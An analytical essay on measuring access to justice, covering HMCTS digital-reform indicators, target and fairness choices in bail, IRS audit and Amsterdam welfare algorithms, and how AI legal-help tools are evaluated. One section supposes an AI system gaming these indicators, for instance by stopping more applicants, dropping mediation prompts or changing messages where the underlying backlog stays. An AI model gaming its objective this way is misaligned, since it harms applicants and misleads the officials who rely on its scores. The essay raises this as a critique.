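In 2023, HMCTS planned to survey people at the end of their cases. That December, after an international conference in Slovenia, an official reported in HMCTS's *Sharing our expertise on access to justice on a global stage* (2023) that other countries were already doing this. A year later, HMCTS was still exploring how to run such surveys. In 2019, Byrom had recommended measuring perceptions of fairness, and her 2024 report still listed a lack of research on whether people had become more or less willing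 to use the legal system.

### The Ministry of Justice's verdict

The assessments describe how services perform. HMCTS states that they don't measure the effect of the reforms, which the Ministry of Justice evaluated separately. The ministry published its overall findings in March 2026, in a thematic report and a shorter *HMCTS Reform Evaluation Thematic Report Summary* (2026).

An evaluation of this kind starts from a theory of change, the chain of steps by which a programme is supposed to reach its goal. Frontier Economics was one of the two firms that evaluated the civil, family and tribunal services. Its *Evaluation of HMCTS digital reform programme finds improvements for many* gives a short version of the chain for those services. People would start and manage cases online, this would reduce time, effort and cost, and access to justice would improve as a result. The last step most needs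 testing. Showing that people saved time is good evidence for the middle step but not for improved access to justice, as default judgments in debt cases show.

Some of the evidence came from a survey of 2,297 legal professionals and interviews with 142 people, including public users, lawyers, judges and staff, described in the Ministry of Justice's *HMCTS Reform Evaluation Thematic Report Technical Appendix* (September 2025). New Law Journal's *Digital reform a 'mixed experience' so far* (2025) took its headline from the lawyers' experience and reported that judges felt the new services had added to their administrative work. The Law Society's *Investing in digital services key to unlocking access to civil justice* (2025) quoted its president as saying the same evaluation clearly showed that reliable technology can strengthen access to justice. Both readings may be fair, since a system can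 be easier for one group to use and create more work for another.

The overall evaluation claims "strong evidence" that the system is just, proportionate and accessible. But it had limited evidence on whether people perceived the system as fair, and it lacked baseline data from before the reforms.

The evidence supports only part of the headline. "Accessible" has the best support, at least in that many people can now start a case online, and HMCTS's assessments also support this. In early 2024, 82% of people who began an immigration or asylum appeal online completed the form. "Just" has much less support. The evidence on perceived fairness is thin, which wouldn't be decisive if there were good evidence that decisions were correct and that people obtained what they won. HMCTS's assessments can't provide that evidence, for the reasons already given.

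The missing baseline matters even more, because HMCTS promised to "maintain or improve" access to justice, which can only be judged against the past. Without earlier data, an evaluator can ask people whether things seem better or compare digital users with paper users, but the two groups differ in age, in the cases they bring and probably in confidence. Older figures can be hard to use even where they exist. The median asylum appeal took 45, 33 and 22 weeks in the first quarters of 2018, 2019 and 2020, and 39 weeks among online appeals received in early 2023. The earlier figures cover appeals that finished in the quarter, not those received in it, and the pandemic created a backlog before the 2023 figure. The assessments describe the state of the services without comparing it to the past, and the evaluation that was meant to make the comparison lacked much of the data, so nobody yet knows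 whether HMCTS kept its promise.

### What would change if these indicators became an objective

HMCTS wrote the indicators to help people find problems in its digital services, not as an objective for an AI system, so it would be unfair to fault them for being a bad one. But others are already reusing the work. The OECD's *Measuring and improving access to justice in court services* offers the British model for other countries to adapt, and the Justice Action Coalition's *JAC Measurement Framework Fact Sheet 2026* (2025) summarizes it as measuring how easily people use court services, whether they face delays, and whether outcomes differ between groups. That summary accurately describes what HMCTS mostly measured, but a software specification based on it would omit lawful decisions and remedies.

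A system trained or tuned to improve the published indicators could close the 14-point gap in probate by stopping more white applicants' cases, which would help nobody. It could also reduce stops for everyone by letting mismatched names through, but some families would then have a grant that a bank refused to accept. If the objective were for more people to apply without a lawyer, the system could achieve it by playing down the occasions when they need one.

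The digital completion rate, the share of people who finish an online form after starting it, has a similar problem. The rate for money claims is under 50%, partly because the service encourages people to consider mediation before they sue, and some of them settle. A system rewarded for completed forms would score higher if it stopped suggesting mediation. It could also raise its score by screening out more people at the beginning, since those who fail the eligibility questions don't count in the rate.

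Some of HMCTS's improvements show how an indicator can move without a change in the outcome it is meant to measure. HMCTS was getting many complaints and calls about probate because cases were late. It worked on the backlog and gave applicants a website where they could check progress, but it also told them to expect a case to take about 16 weeks instead of 8. Telling applicants the truth about the delay was right, and it probably saved them some worry. But an AI system with fewer complaints as its objective would have little reason to work on the backlog or build the website, because correcting the message is much easier than clearing a backlog.

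The biggest change would be losing the investigation. HMCTS responded to a gap by reading 60 files, which led it to the naming rule. A system that optimises the gap directly acts on the number before anyone knows the cause. Missing evidence would also become a more serious problem. HMCTS's analysts can write that they know little about paper users and keep it in mind, but a system whose objective includes only online cases has no reason to preserve the paper service. By the theorem about incomplete objectives, such a system would tend to sacrifice anything the indicators leave out, which here includes whether the decision was lawful and whether the winner was paid.

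## Can a better target or a fairness rule repair the objective?

If a system tends to sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out, the obvious response is to add what is missing. Developers can change the target, which is the outcome a model learns to predict, or keep the target and add a fairness rule, which limits how differently the system may treat different groups. Researchers and journalists have examined these repairs in bail decisions, tax audits and welfare applications. Nobody designed the systems they studied to widen access to justice, but each would help a public body decide whom to jail, audit or investigate. There is also better data on these systems than on the English court programme.

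### Bail and the aims that a target leaves out

When American judges decide bail, they choose whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law told judges to consider only the risk that the defendant wouldn't come back to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict this risk, using arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They then simulated a court that jailed the defendants the model ranked as riskiest.

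The simulated court could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges had, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with the same number of failures to appear. The judges had released about half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released then missed court. To find out why, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions. They concluded that a key problem was that judges treat noise as a signal.

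The comparison is unfair to the judges if they had goals beyond the one the model was built for. Suppose a homeless man charged with trespassing has a 30% chance of missing court, and a man charged with threatening his former partner has a 20% chance. A judge who jails only the second man has made a mistake if only court attendance matters, but perhaps not if the former partner's safety matters too. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this omitted-payoff bias. It arises when researchers score a human decision by one outcome, but the decision-maker also cared about other outcomes. The model's advantage may then come from leaving out important outcomes that the human considered.

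They checked for this bias by looking at outcomes the model wasn't trained to predict. In the simulations, every category of crime, including violent crime, also fell, and the court could get these gains while reducing racial disparities. This is good evidence that the better attendance didn't come with more violence or more unequal jailing.

However, this evidence covers only outcomes that somebody recorded. A judge might release a woman because she would otherwise lose her job, or because nobody else can look after her children. If the court's data doesn't contain these facts, researchers can't tell whether the model's choices would lead to more lost jobs or more children left without care than the judges' choices. Training a more powerful model on the same data wouldn't supply the missing facts.

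The data also couldn't show what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A judge may have jailed a man because he said in court that he was leaving town. If this isn't in the records, the model will treat him like other men with his charge and criminal history, many of whom came back to court.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, which they could do because courts assigned cases to them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of every 1,000 defendants and a strict one releases 800. Researchers know how all 900 behaved, so they can remove the 100 whom the model rates riskiest, as if the lenient judge had jailed them, and compare the remaining 800 with the 800 whom the strict judge released. This tests whether the model would choose better than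 the strict judge whom else to jail, without guessing how people who were never released would have behaved.

Simulating a court that jails fewer people requires estimating how some defendants whom the judges jailed would have behaved if released. The researchers based these estimates on similar people whom judges had released, so the 41.9% figure is less certain than it looks. The simulation also assumes that the court follows the model, but real judges could ignore it.

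Even an accurate prediction doesn't show that jail is the right response. The target counts a man who fled the state and a man who misread his court date as the same failure, though a text message might have been enough for the second man. Three of the study's researchers and Manish Raghavan later made a more general point in *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023), warning that algorithms often "predict one thing, while hoping for another". For example, a recommender system predicts clicks in the hope of finding what people like.

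### Who gets a tax audit

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also has missing outcomes, because it usually learns that a tax return is wrong only if it audits the return. Unlike the bail courts, however, it selects some cases at random, auditing those returns for research. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others and, if so, why. They used nearly 72,000 of the random audits, along with about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 ordinary audits.

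The IRS doesn't record race, so they had to estimate it. They started with the Black share of the population and adjusted it for each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood, using Bayes' rule. In terms of odds, the calculation is

odds that a taxpayer is Black = population odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio,

where each ratio says how much more common that name or neighbourhood is among Black people than among everyone else. Suppose 12% of the population is Black, a taxpayer's surname is four times as common among Black people, her neighbourhood is three times as common, and her first name is equally common in both groups. The odds are 0.12/0.88 × 4 × 3, or about 1.64, which is a probability of 62%. The method assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated once race is known, which the researchers admit is probably false. They got similar results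 from neighbourhood alone.

They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first counts the woman in the example as 62% of a Black taxpayer and 38% of a non-Black one. This blurs the groups together, so it will tend to understate the gap. The second fits a straight line through audit rates at different probabilities of being Black and reads off the values at 0% and 100%. This will tend to overstate the gap if, for example, people with distinctively Black names are also poorer and the IRS audits poorer people more. The researchers checked the direction of these errors by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include race. The errors went in the expected directions, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

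By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others. In the lower estimate, it audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of everyone else. Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a tax benefit for low-paid workers. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, and the IRS audits claimants more than most people, but together these factors accounted for only about a fifth of the gap. Most of the rest arose because, among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others.

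Software selected most of these returns without using race as an input. Differences in underreporting didn't fully explain the gap, because Black claimants faced higher audit rates than non-Black claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax. Elzayn and colleagues traced much of the gap to the software's target.

### Three ways to rank two taxpayers

An invented example with two taxpayers shows how a target can do this. The first probably claimed slightly too much credit. The second probably filed correctly, but if he didn't, he hid a lot of business income, and only a small part of the lost tax would appear as excess credit.

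| | Taxpayer A | Taxpayer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the return is wrong | 80% | 20% |
| Tax owed if it is wrong | $500 | $10,000 |
| Part of that due to overclaimed credits | $500 | $1,000 |
| Expected tax owed | $400 | $2,000 |
| Expected overclaimed credits | $400 | $200 |

An agency looking for any error would audit A first, and one looking for the most tax owed would audit B first. Earlier research cited by Elzayn and colleagues compared roughly these two kinds of target and studied how the choice affects taxpayers at different incomes. Elzayn and colleagues themselves compare the targets in the table's last two rows. Both count dollars, but the IRS's main program for auditing claimants looked for overclaimed credits, which again puts A first. If a minister asked only whether the software "targets the money", the truthful answer would be yes for either target.

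The researchers couldn't publish the confidential IRS model, so they built their own models using largely the same information. They also simulated perfect foresight, in which the IRS knows in advance what every audit will find. In each simulation, the IRS audits the same share of claimants as it actually did, about 1.45%.

| How the IRS chooses claimants to audit | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreported tax found per audit |
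|---|---|---|---|
| Actual selection for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | Not part of the simulation |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Perfect foresight of overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Perfect foresight of total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

Changing the target reverses the disparity and finds more unpaid tax per audit. This happens because Black claimants and others tend to misreport different things. An estimated 27% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a child or other dependant, compared with 16% of others. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that marriage rates are one reason, because the rules can prevent a man from claiming his unmarried partner's child even if he helps support the child. Claimants who hid very large business incomes were disproportionately not Black.

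The target was only part of the problem, though. With perfect foresight, looking for overclaimed credits creates a gap of 1.1 percentage points, but using the prediction model widens it to 1.8. The researchers suggest that the available data may predict mistakes better for some groups than for others, for example because it includes more information about some people's custody of their children. This extra disparity would still need fixing even if Congress insisted on pursuing overclaimed credits.

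The new target also wouldn't make audit rates equal, since other claimants would face nearly four times the audit rate of Black claimants. One can defend that gap as the result of pursuing the largest sums of unpaid tax, but it would fail the test of equal experience that HMCTS applied to its services. The gap is also wider than it would be under perfect foresight, so differences in who underreports most don't fully explain it.

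### What the better target costs

Audits of business income need skilled staff. The IRS spends about $370 to audit a claimant's return with substantial business income, compared with $23 for other claimants' returns. The new target would raise the share of such returns among those audited from 3% to 93%. At these averages, the cost per audit would rise from about $33 to $345.

The extra cost is worth paying if the number of audits stays the same, since the agency would spend about $310 more per audit to find about $4,200 more in tax. With a fixed budget, however, the agency would find roughly $180 for every dollar it spends under the old target and roughly $29 under the new one. This arithmetic is crude, because the IRS would find less per audit as it worked further down either list. Even so, an agency that maximised tax found per dollar spent could easily return to auditing poor families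 by post.

Postal audits are cheap partly because the taxpayer has to do so much of the work. If she doesn't reply with proof by the deadline, the IRS generally refuses the credit, and in many of these audits it holds back her refund until the audit is over. As with a default judgment in a debt case, a person who may have been entitled to the money can lose it by not responding.

The focus on claimants was a political choice, not a modeller's oversight. Elzayn and colleagues trace the high audit rate to a 1997 deal between House Republicans and the Clinton administration that kept funding for the credit in exchange for tougher enforcement. A data scientist could change the target quickly, but whether the IRS should look for wrongly claimed children or hidden business income is a political question.

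The findings became public in January 2023. Kamath, Ng and Shanthikumar (2024) report that congressional leaders called for a closer look at race in IRS enforcement. In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial work supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face higher audit rates. In September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce audits by mail focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and some other refundable credits.

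This spares many people an audit, but it differs from changing the target. If the IRS halved its audits of claimants and chose whom to audit the same way, the rates of 3.00% and 1.04% would fall to 1.50% and 0.52%. The gap in percentage points would also halve, but a Black claimant would still be nearly three times as likely as another claimant to be audited.

### Amsterdam picks a fairness rule

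Amsterdam tried the other kind of repair. In 2019 the city began work on Smart Check, a model to screen every new welfare application and flag those that should be investigated. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more real errors and avoid bias. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

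The city was unusually careful. It chose a type of model whose scores people can explain, and left out gender, nationality and age. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and learned from about 3,400 past investigations. The city also gave the journalists its code. It couldn't legally give them data on individual applicants, so it ran their tests on the real data and sent back the totals.

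The city also had to decide what would make a model fair. The methodology in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* defines four measures and gives the first model's results for each. An applicant is wrongly flagged if the model flagged them but human reviewers saw nothing that justified an investigation.

| Measure | What it calculates | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
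|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants whom the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flags, the share it flags wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Of all applicants, the share it flags wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of those with nothing to investigate, the share it flags | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model appears biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures, but against Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. In the dispute over COMPAS, the critics relied on the false positive rate and the company on the false discovery rate.

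Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that a needless investigation is a burden and no group should carry more than its share. Officials rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. The city based its choice on what happens to the people it investigates, which most public bodies do not do.

### Why one model can't pass every test

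If two groups make errors at different rates, a model that isn't perfect can't satisfy all these measures together. Two of the bail study's authors proved a version of this in 2016, again with Raghavan, and Alexandra Chouldechova proved another soon afterwards. Her version follows from an identity:

false positive rate = (share with errors ÷ share without) × (false discovery rate ÷ (1 − false discovery rate)) × share of errors found.

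The first term depends only on the group's rate of errors, which statisticians call its base rate. If two groups have different base rates but the same false discovery rate and the same share of errors found, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 20 people in group A and 50 in group B have made an error that matters. The model correctly flags 80% of those people in each group, which is 16 in A and 40 in B. The only remaining choice is how many people it wrongly flags.

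| Fairness rule | Wrongly flagged, A and B | False discovery rate | False positive rate | False positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal false discovery rate | 4 and 10 | 20% and 20% | 5% and 20% | 4% and 10% |
| Equal false positive rate | 8 and 5 | 33% and 11% | 10% and 10% | 8% and 5% |
| Equal false positive share | 8 and 8 | 33% and 17% | 10% and 16% | 8% and 8% |

Satisfying any one rule violates the others, and none achieves statistical parity, because the model flags more people in B under every rule. Under Amsterdam's rule, shown in the last row, the model wrongly flags the same number of people in each group. But only 50 people in group B did nothing wrong, compared with 80 in group A, so an honest applicant is more likely to be investigated if she belongs to B.

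Lighthouse Reports goes too far in saying that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. The theorem rules out perfect scores on several measures at once, but it doesn't stop developers from improving a bad model on all of them. In the example, a model could even have equal false discovery rates and equal false positive rates, if the city accepted finding 80% of the errors in group A and only 20% in group B. Somebody still has to decide which inequality to accept, unless the model makes no mistakes or the groups have the same base rate.

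Nobody knows the true base rates in Amsterdam. The published figures imply that reviewers considered about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the test data worth investigating. The groups may have differed that much, or reviewers may have been more suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, in which case some of the flags counted as correct were also mistakes. All four measures rely on the reviewers' labels, so none can detect this bias.

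### Reweighting and the pilot

The first model failed by the city's own measure. It was about 30% more likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant wrongly than a Dutch one, and nearly twice as likely to do so for applicants with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one. ("Western" is itself a choice. In a bias analysis of another algorithm, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, the city followed the national statistics office, which counts Turkey as non-Western but Indonesia and Japan as Western.)

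The team corrected the model by reweighting its training data. If reviewers had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants as worth investigating, the usual version of the method would count each of the 60 as 0.83 of a person and each of the 40 as 1.25, giving both groups a weighted total of 50. Among the remaining applicants, it would give the non-Western ones more weight and the Western ones less. The weighted training data would then have no overall link between nationality and the label.

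This worked by the city's measure, as wrongful flags were almost equally common among Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and that difference also grew. The city hadn't looked at parents, so its chosen measure didn't show this.

The pilot ran in spring and summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The joint investigation reports that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at picking the right ones. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

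The city gives a more favourable account on its research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile. The journalists provide published totals and a plausible explanation: more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas the old process flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. A model that learns from such data and keeps the same cut-off will probably flag too many people. But Lighthouse Reports also says that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so neither the city nor the journalists could directly compare the two methods over the same months.

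On bias, "inconclusive" may be about right, because a small pilot can't establish whether a system is fair. Suppose the pilot had included 800 women and 800 men, and the model had wrongly flagged 61 women and 50 men, or 22% more women than men. If the model treated women and men alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

The city therefore had to decide who bore the burden of proof. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, though he and others wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and improve it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

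Stopping also had a drawback, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. It had made no comparable effort to correct their errors. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, has called the decision "a bit like no decision". He has a point, since the city abandoned the model over evidence similar to what it already had about its caseworkers.

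### Whether to investigate at all

The strongest objections to Smart Check had come much earlier, and they would have applied even to a model with equal error rates. In late 2021 the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalls, "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

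In March 2022 the Participation Council told the city to stop. It objected that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, and that the city was using personal data without enough transparency or democratic control. It also argued that the project was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The team continued the project, but removed age and other variables that might discriminate and took more care to justify its use of data.

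No fairness rule can answer the objection about proportion. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and that a model finds 24 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the honest applicants. It would flag 97 honest people, about four for every fraud it found. A fairness rule could spread those 97 equally among nationalities, but it would not reduce their number. The city could even satisfy the rule by increasing the number, if the model wrongly flagged more people in the group that had been better off until the false positive shares were equal.

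The city could reply that it was looking for any serious error, which is much more common than fraud, and that finding one early can save the applicant from debt later. It expected Smart Check to keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection. It also kept humans in charge. The model's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a national list of government algorithms, says that one employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would make the final decision. These benefits and safeguards matter, but they have to outweigh the needless investigations, and the pilot didn't show that they did.

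Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, recommended ending the project, partly because nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. A fairness rule also protects only the groups that somebody thought to check. As de Zwart pointed out, equal treatment by nationality doesn't guarantee equal treatment of, say, migrant women in a particular postcode.

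Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology doubts that technical methods can solve the problem. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the university's magazine, Cursor, she says that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened, and that preventing it means dealing with its deeper causes. She finds it difficult to say whether governments should stop using algorithms to detect fraud, but suggests it might be better to concentrate on preventing fraud.

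The three cases suggest when a repair has a good chance of working. The IRS could switch to total underreporting because its random audits had already measured it and showed who would gain and lose before anyone changed the real system. The bail researchers could check violent crime because courts record it, but they couldn't check what jail did to a defendant's family. Amsterdam had only its reviewers' opinions, which were among the things it needed to test. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a later letter on discrimination in its welfare department, the city executive told the council that it couldn't prevent bias entirely, because everyone has some. It planned a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to find out how much bias affects the results. Random checks would give any later model better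 data, but they would also mean investigating people nobody suspects.

Better data would not settle what the model should look for. Every version of Smart Check was built to find people who might get money they weren't owed. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Such a model would be closer to what Byrom and Sandefur mean by access to justice, and a mistake would usually mean an unnecessary letter rather than a home visit. It would be harder to train, because people who never apply leave no applications to use as training data, and the city would first have to find some of them by other means.

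## Do tests of AI legal help show whether people get closer to justice?

Many people with legal problems now describe them to a chatbot on their own initiative, whereas Amsterdam would have had to seek out people who never apply for welfare. Researchers have begun to study those conversations, and courts and developers have begun to test the answers. In principle, a good test could measure whether people end up with what the law entitles them to, which the English court service's indicators did not.

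Most tests of AI legal help do not measure whether people get closer to justice. Sargeant's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI in administrative, civil and family justice for the Nuffield Foundation. According to Legal Futures' *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, she found plenty of evidence on efficiency and on how well AI performs particular tasks, but very little on whether it helps people seek justice. Her central finding was that evaluations "have not yet measured the outcomes that matter most" to the people the justice system serves.

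The table shows five things an evaluator could measure about an assistant for tenants who need repairs. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Result for the tenants' assistant | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 10,000 tenants asked it a question | Whether the answers were right |
| Quality of answers | Housing lawyers approve 95% of its answers to test questions | Whether tenants ask questions like those |
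| Robustness to real users | The lawyers approve 80% when tenants write the questions | Whether tenants understand the answers and act on them |
| What people do next | 40% of users send the landlord a formal letter | Whether the landlord does anything |
| How the dispute ends | 30% of users have the repairs within three months | How many would have had them anyway |

Each measure is closer to access to justice than the one above it, but usually harder to collect. A developer could improve results on any of the first four without getting any more repairs done.

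### Counting users and hours

Malik (2026), writing for Global Voices in a series produced with HiiL, gives two typical usage figures. Podus AI, a Nigerian service that explains people's rights and drafts complaints, has signed up more than 33,000 users since March 2024. Hear Me Out, an Australian tool that helps people find the right complaints body, assisted more than 400 complaints in its pilot. The second figure is more informative, because a complaint is a step somebody took, while a registered user may have asked one question and left. Malik points out that neither figure shows what happened after people complained.

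Developers often add a satisfaction rating. Beagle+, a chatbot run by the People's Law School in British Columbia, had over 6,000 users in the period covered by Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, and 79% of those who responded said it was helpful. But the developers had found the chatbot reinforcing a common misconception that private car sales are always final. Someone who had bought a faulty car and already believed this would have had no reason to rate the answer unhelpful, and would have given up a claim she might have won.

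Hours saved are a measure of the provider's work. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people with experience of public defence in the United States, where the state provides a lawyer for defendants who can't afford one. The interviewees saw the most promise in using AI to go through large volumes of digital evidence, and the least in courtroom work and defence strategy. Most (59%) had not used AI professionally.

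Cheong and colleagues cite caseloads of up to 525 misdemeanours for one public defender in Utah. If software saved a lawyer with that caseload 100 hours a year, it would free about 11 minutes per client. An 11-minute phone call before a hearing could help a client a lot. But the office could instead give the lawyer more cases, and the measured hours saved would be the same.

### What counts as a good answer

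Before grading answers, an evaluator has to decide what the assistant is for. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative* is compiling a list of the tasks involved in solving a civil legal problem. They include understanding the problem and planning a response, which people do alone, as well as paperwork, screening and sorting by court staff, and settlement negotiations. An answer that is good for one task can be useless for another. For example, a clear explanation of eviction law doesn't help a tenant decide whether to sign the agreement her landlord's lawyer has just handed her.

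Somebody also has to choose the criteria, and lawyers and users notice different things. A housing lawyer will spot a wrong deadline that the tenant can't, but may not notice that the tenant doesn't understand one of the sentences. A checklist written only by lawyers might also leave out tone, which matters to users. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, from the British law reform charity JUSTICE, describes some people asking chatbots for answers without legalese and others asking for emotional support. But people who tested an Alaska court chatbot for bereaved families were tired of condolences and wanted them removed.

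The criteria can also conflict. JUSTICE cites evidence that training chatbots to be friendly and validating makes them more likely to make mistakes and reinforce false beliefs. If an evaluator adds points for warmth to points for accuracy, a kind but wrong answer may score as well as a curt but correct one.

Adding up points also hides how serious errors are. Suppose two assistants each get one statement in twenty wrong. One misstates the court's opening hours, which wastes someone's bus fare. The other misstates the deadline for responding to an eviction claim, and someone may lose her home as a result. Both assistants would score 95% for accuracy. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that people can't know when to rely on a legal AI tool without evidence on how often it fails, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them in time. He finds that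 existing studies mostly measure how often particular tools fail at a single point in time, and that their methods differ too much for the results to be comparable.

Beagle+'s reported accuracy was 70% in trials with GPT-3.5 and 90% with GPT-4. It reached 99% after the developers improved how the system found source material, filtered its responses and added legal oversight. This is a large improvement, and most users probably benefited, but the accuracy figure does not measure how bad the remaining 1% of answers are.

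### Checklists or preferences?

Evaluators usually convert expert opinion into scores either by writing a rubric (a list of criteria with points attached) or by showing an expert two answers and asking which is better. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods using 30 tasks from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. All the tasks were typical of large commercial practices, such as drafting a checklist for an underwritten share offering, and none involved a person facing eviction.

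To see which method works better, the researchers needed answers whose correct ranking they already knew. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" versions, with different degrees of analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. They then recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. A lawyer scored the three versions against the rubric on some tasks and compared them in pairs on others.

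When lawyers compared two answers, they preferred the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores ranked that answer higher only 54.2% of the time (counting ties as half), which is little better than chance. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for a rubric score.

The difference looks far bigger when the researchers pool the lawyers' judgments. For each task, they ranked the three quality levels and calculated how well the ranking matched the intended one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The average was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Each pair of levels was compared about 17 times on each task, and with that many comparisons, the majority will usually be right even if each comparison is right only two times in three. So the 0.908 average doesn't mean that an individual lawyer's preference is reliable.

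The better answers also tended to be longer, which may have influenced the lawyers. To test this, the researchers ran 300 further comparisons, regenerating the lower-quality answer to reverse which of the two was longer. Assuming that length helps an answer as much as brevity hurts it, they estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answer was associated with length. If that share applied to all the comparisons, removing it would reduce 66.9% to about 56%, hardly better than the rubrics. This probably overstates the bias, since a careful answer about a complicated contract may need more words.

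In legal help, however, a preference for longer answers could be harmful. The developers of Beagle+ and the Alaska chatbot aimed for answers that someone with a sixth-grade reading level could follow. A lawyer comparing two answers for a tenant might well choose the one that covers every exception, even though the tenant would be better off with the one she can finish. Training an assistant on lawyers' preferences could easily make it wordier and raise its score.

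The experiment doesn't show that the rubrics were bad, either. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the three versions mostly did equally well or equally badly on the points the rubrics covered. The rubrics may have missed what makes legal work good, or the prompts may have changed the depth and polish of the answers without changing much that the rubric writers thought essential. Yang and colleagues say that their results can't separate these explanations, and they still see a use for rubrics in showing why one answer beats another. For example, a rubric for tenants could include "states the deadline correctly", and a developer who saw an answer fail that criterion would know what to fix.

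Testers increasingly use language models as graders because lawyers are expensive. In this study, GPT-5.4 also recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by scoring them. But the average correlation between its rankings and the lawyers' was only 0.375 when it compared answers and 0.200 when it scored them with rubrics. A developer who replaced the lawyers with this model would often choose a different winner.

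### Questions that a lawyer has already tidied

Commercial lawyers can at least describe a legal problem properly. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026), two researchers at Yale Law School, argue that benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models, depend on this skill without measuring it. They distinguish legal reasoning, which is applying the law to a well-formed question, from lawyering, which includes turning a person's account into such a question. In every legal benchmark they know of, a legal expert has already done much of the work by selecting the relevant facts, putting them in a sensible order and making the stage of the case clear.

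A benchmark might state that a tenant reported mould in writing on 3 March and that the landlord has not inspected, then ask whether the landlord is in breach. The tenant herself might start with her son's cough and the letting agent's rudeness, then mention that she withheld May's rent because a friend told her she could. She might leave out the letter of 3 March because she doesn't know it matters. A model could answer the benchmark question perfectly and still give her bad advice, especially if it accepted her friend's claim about the rent.

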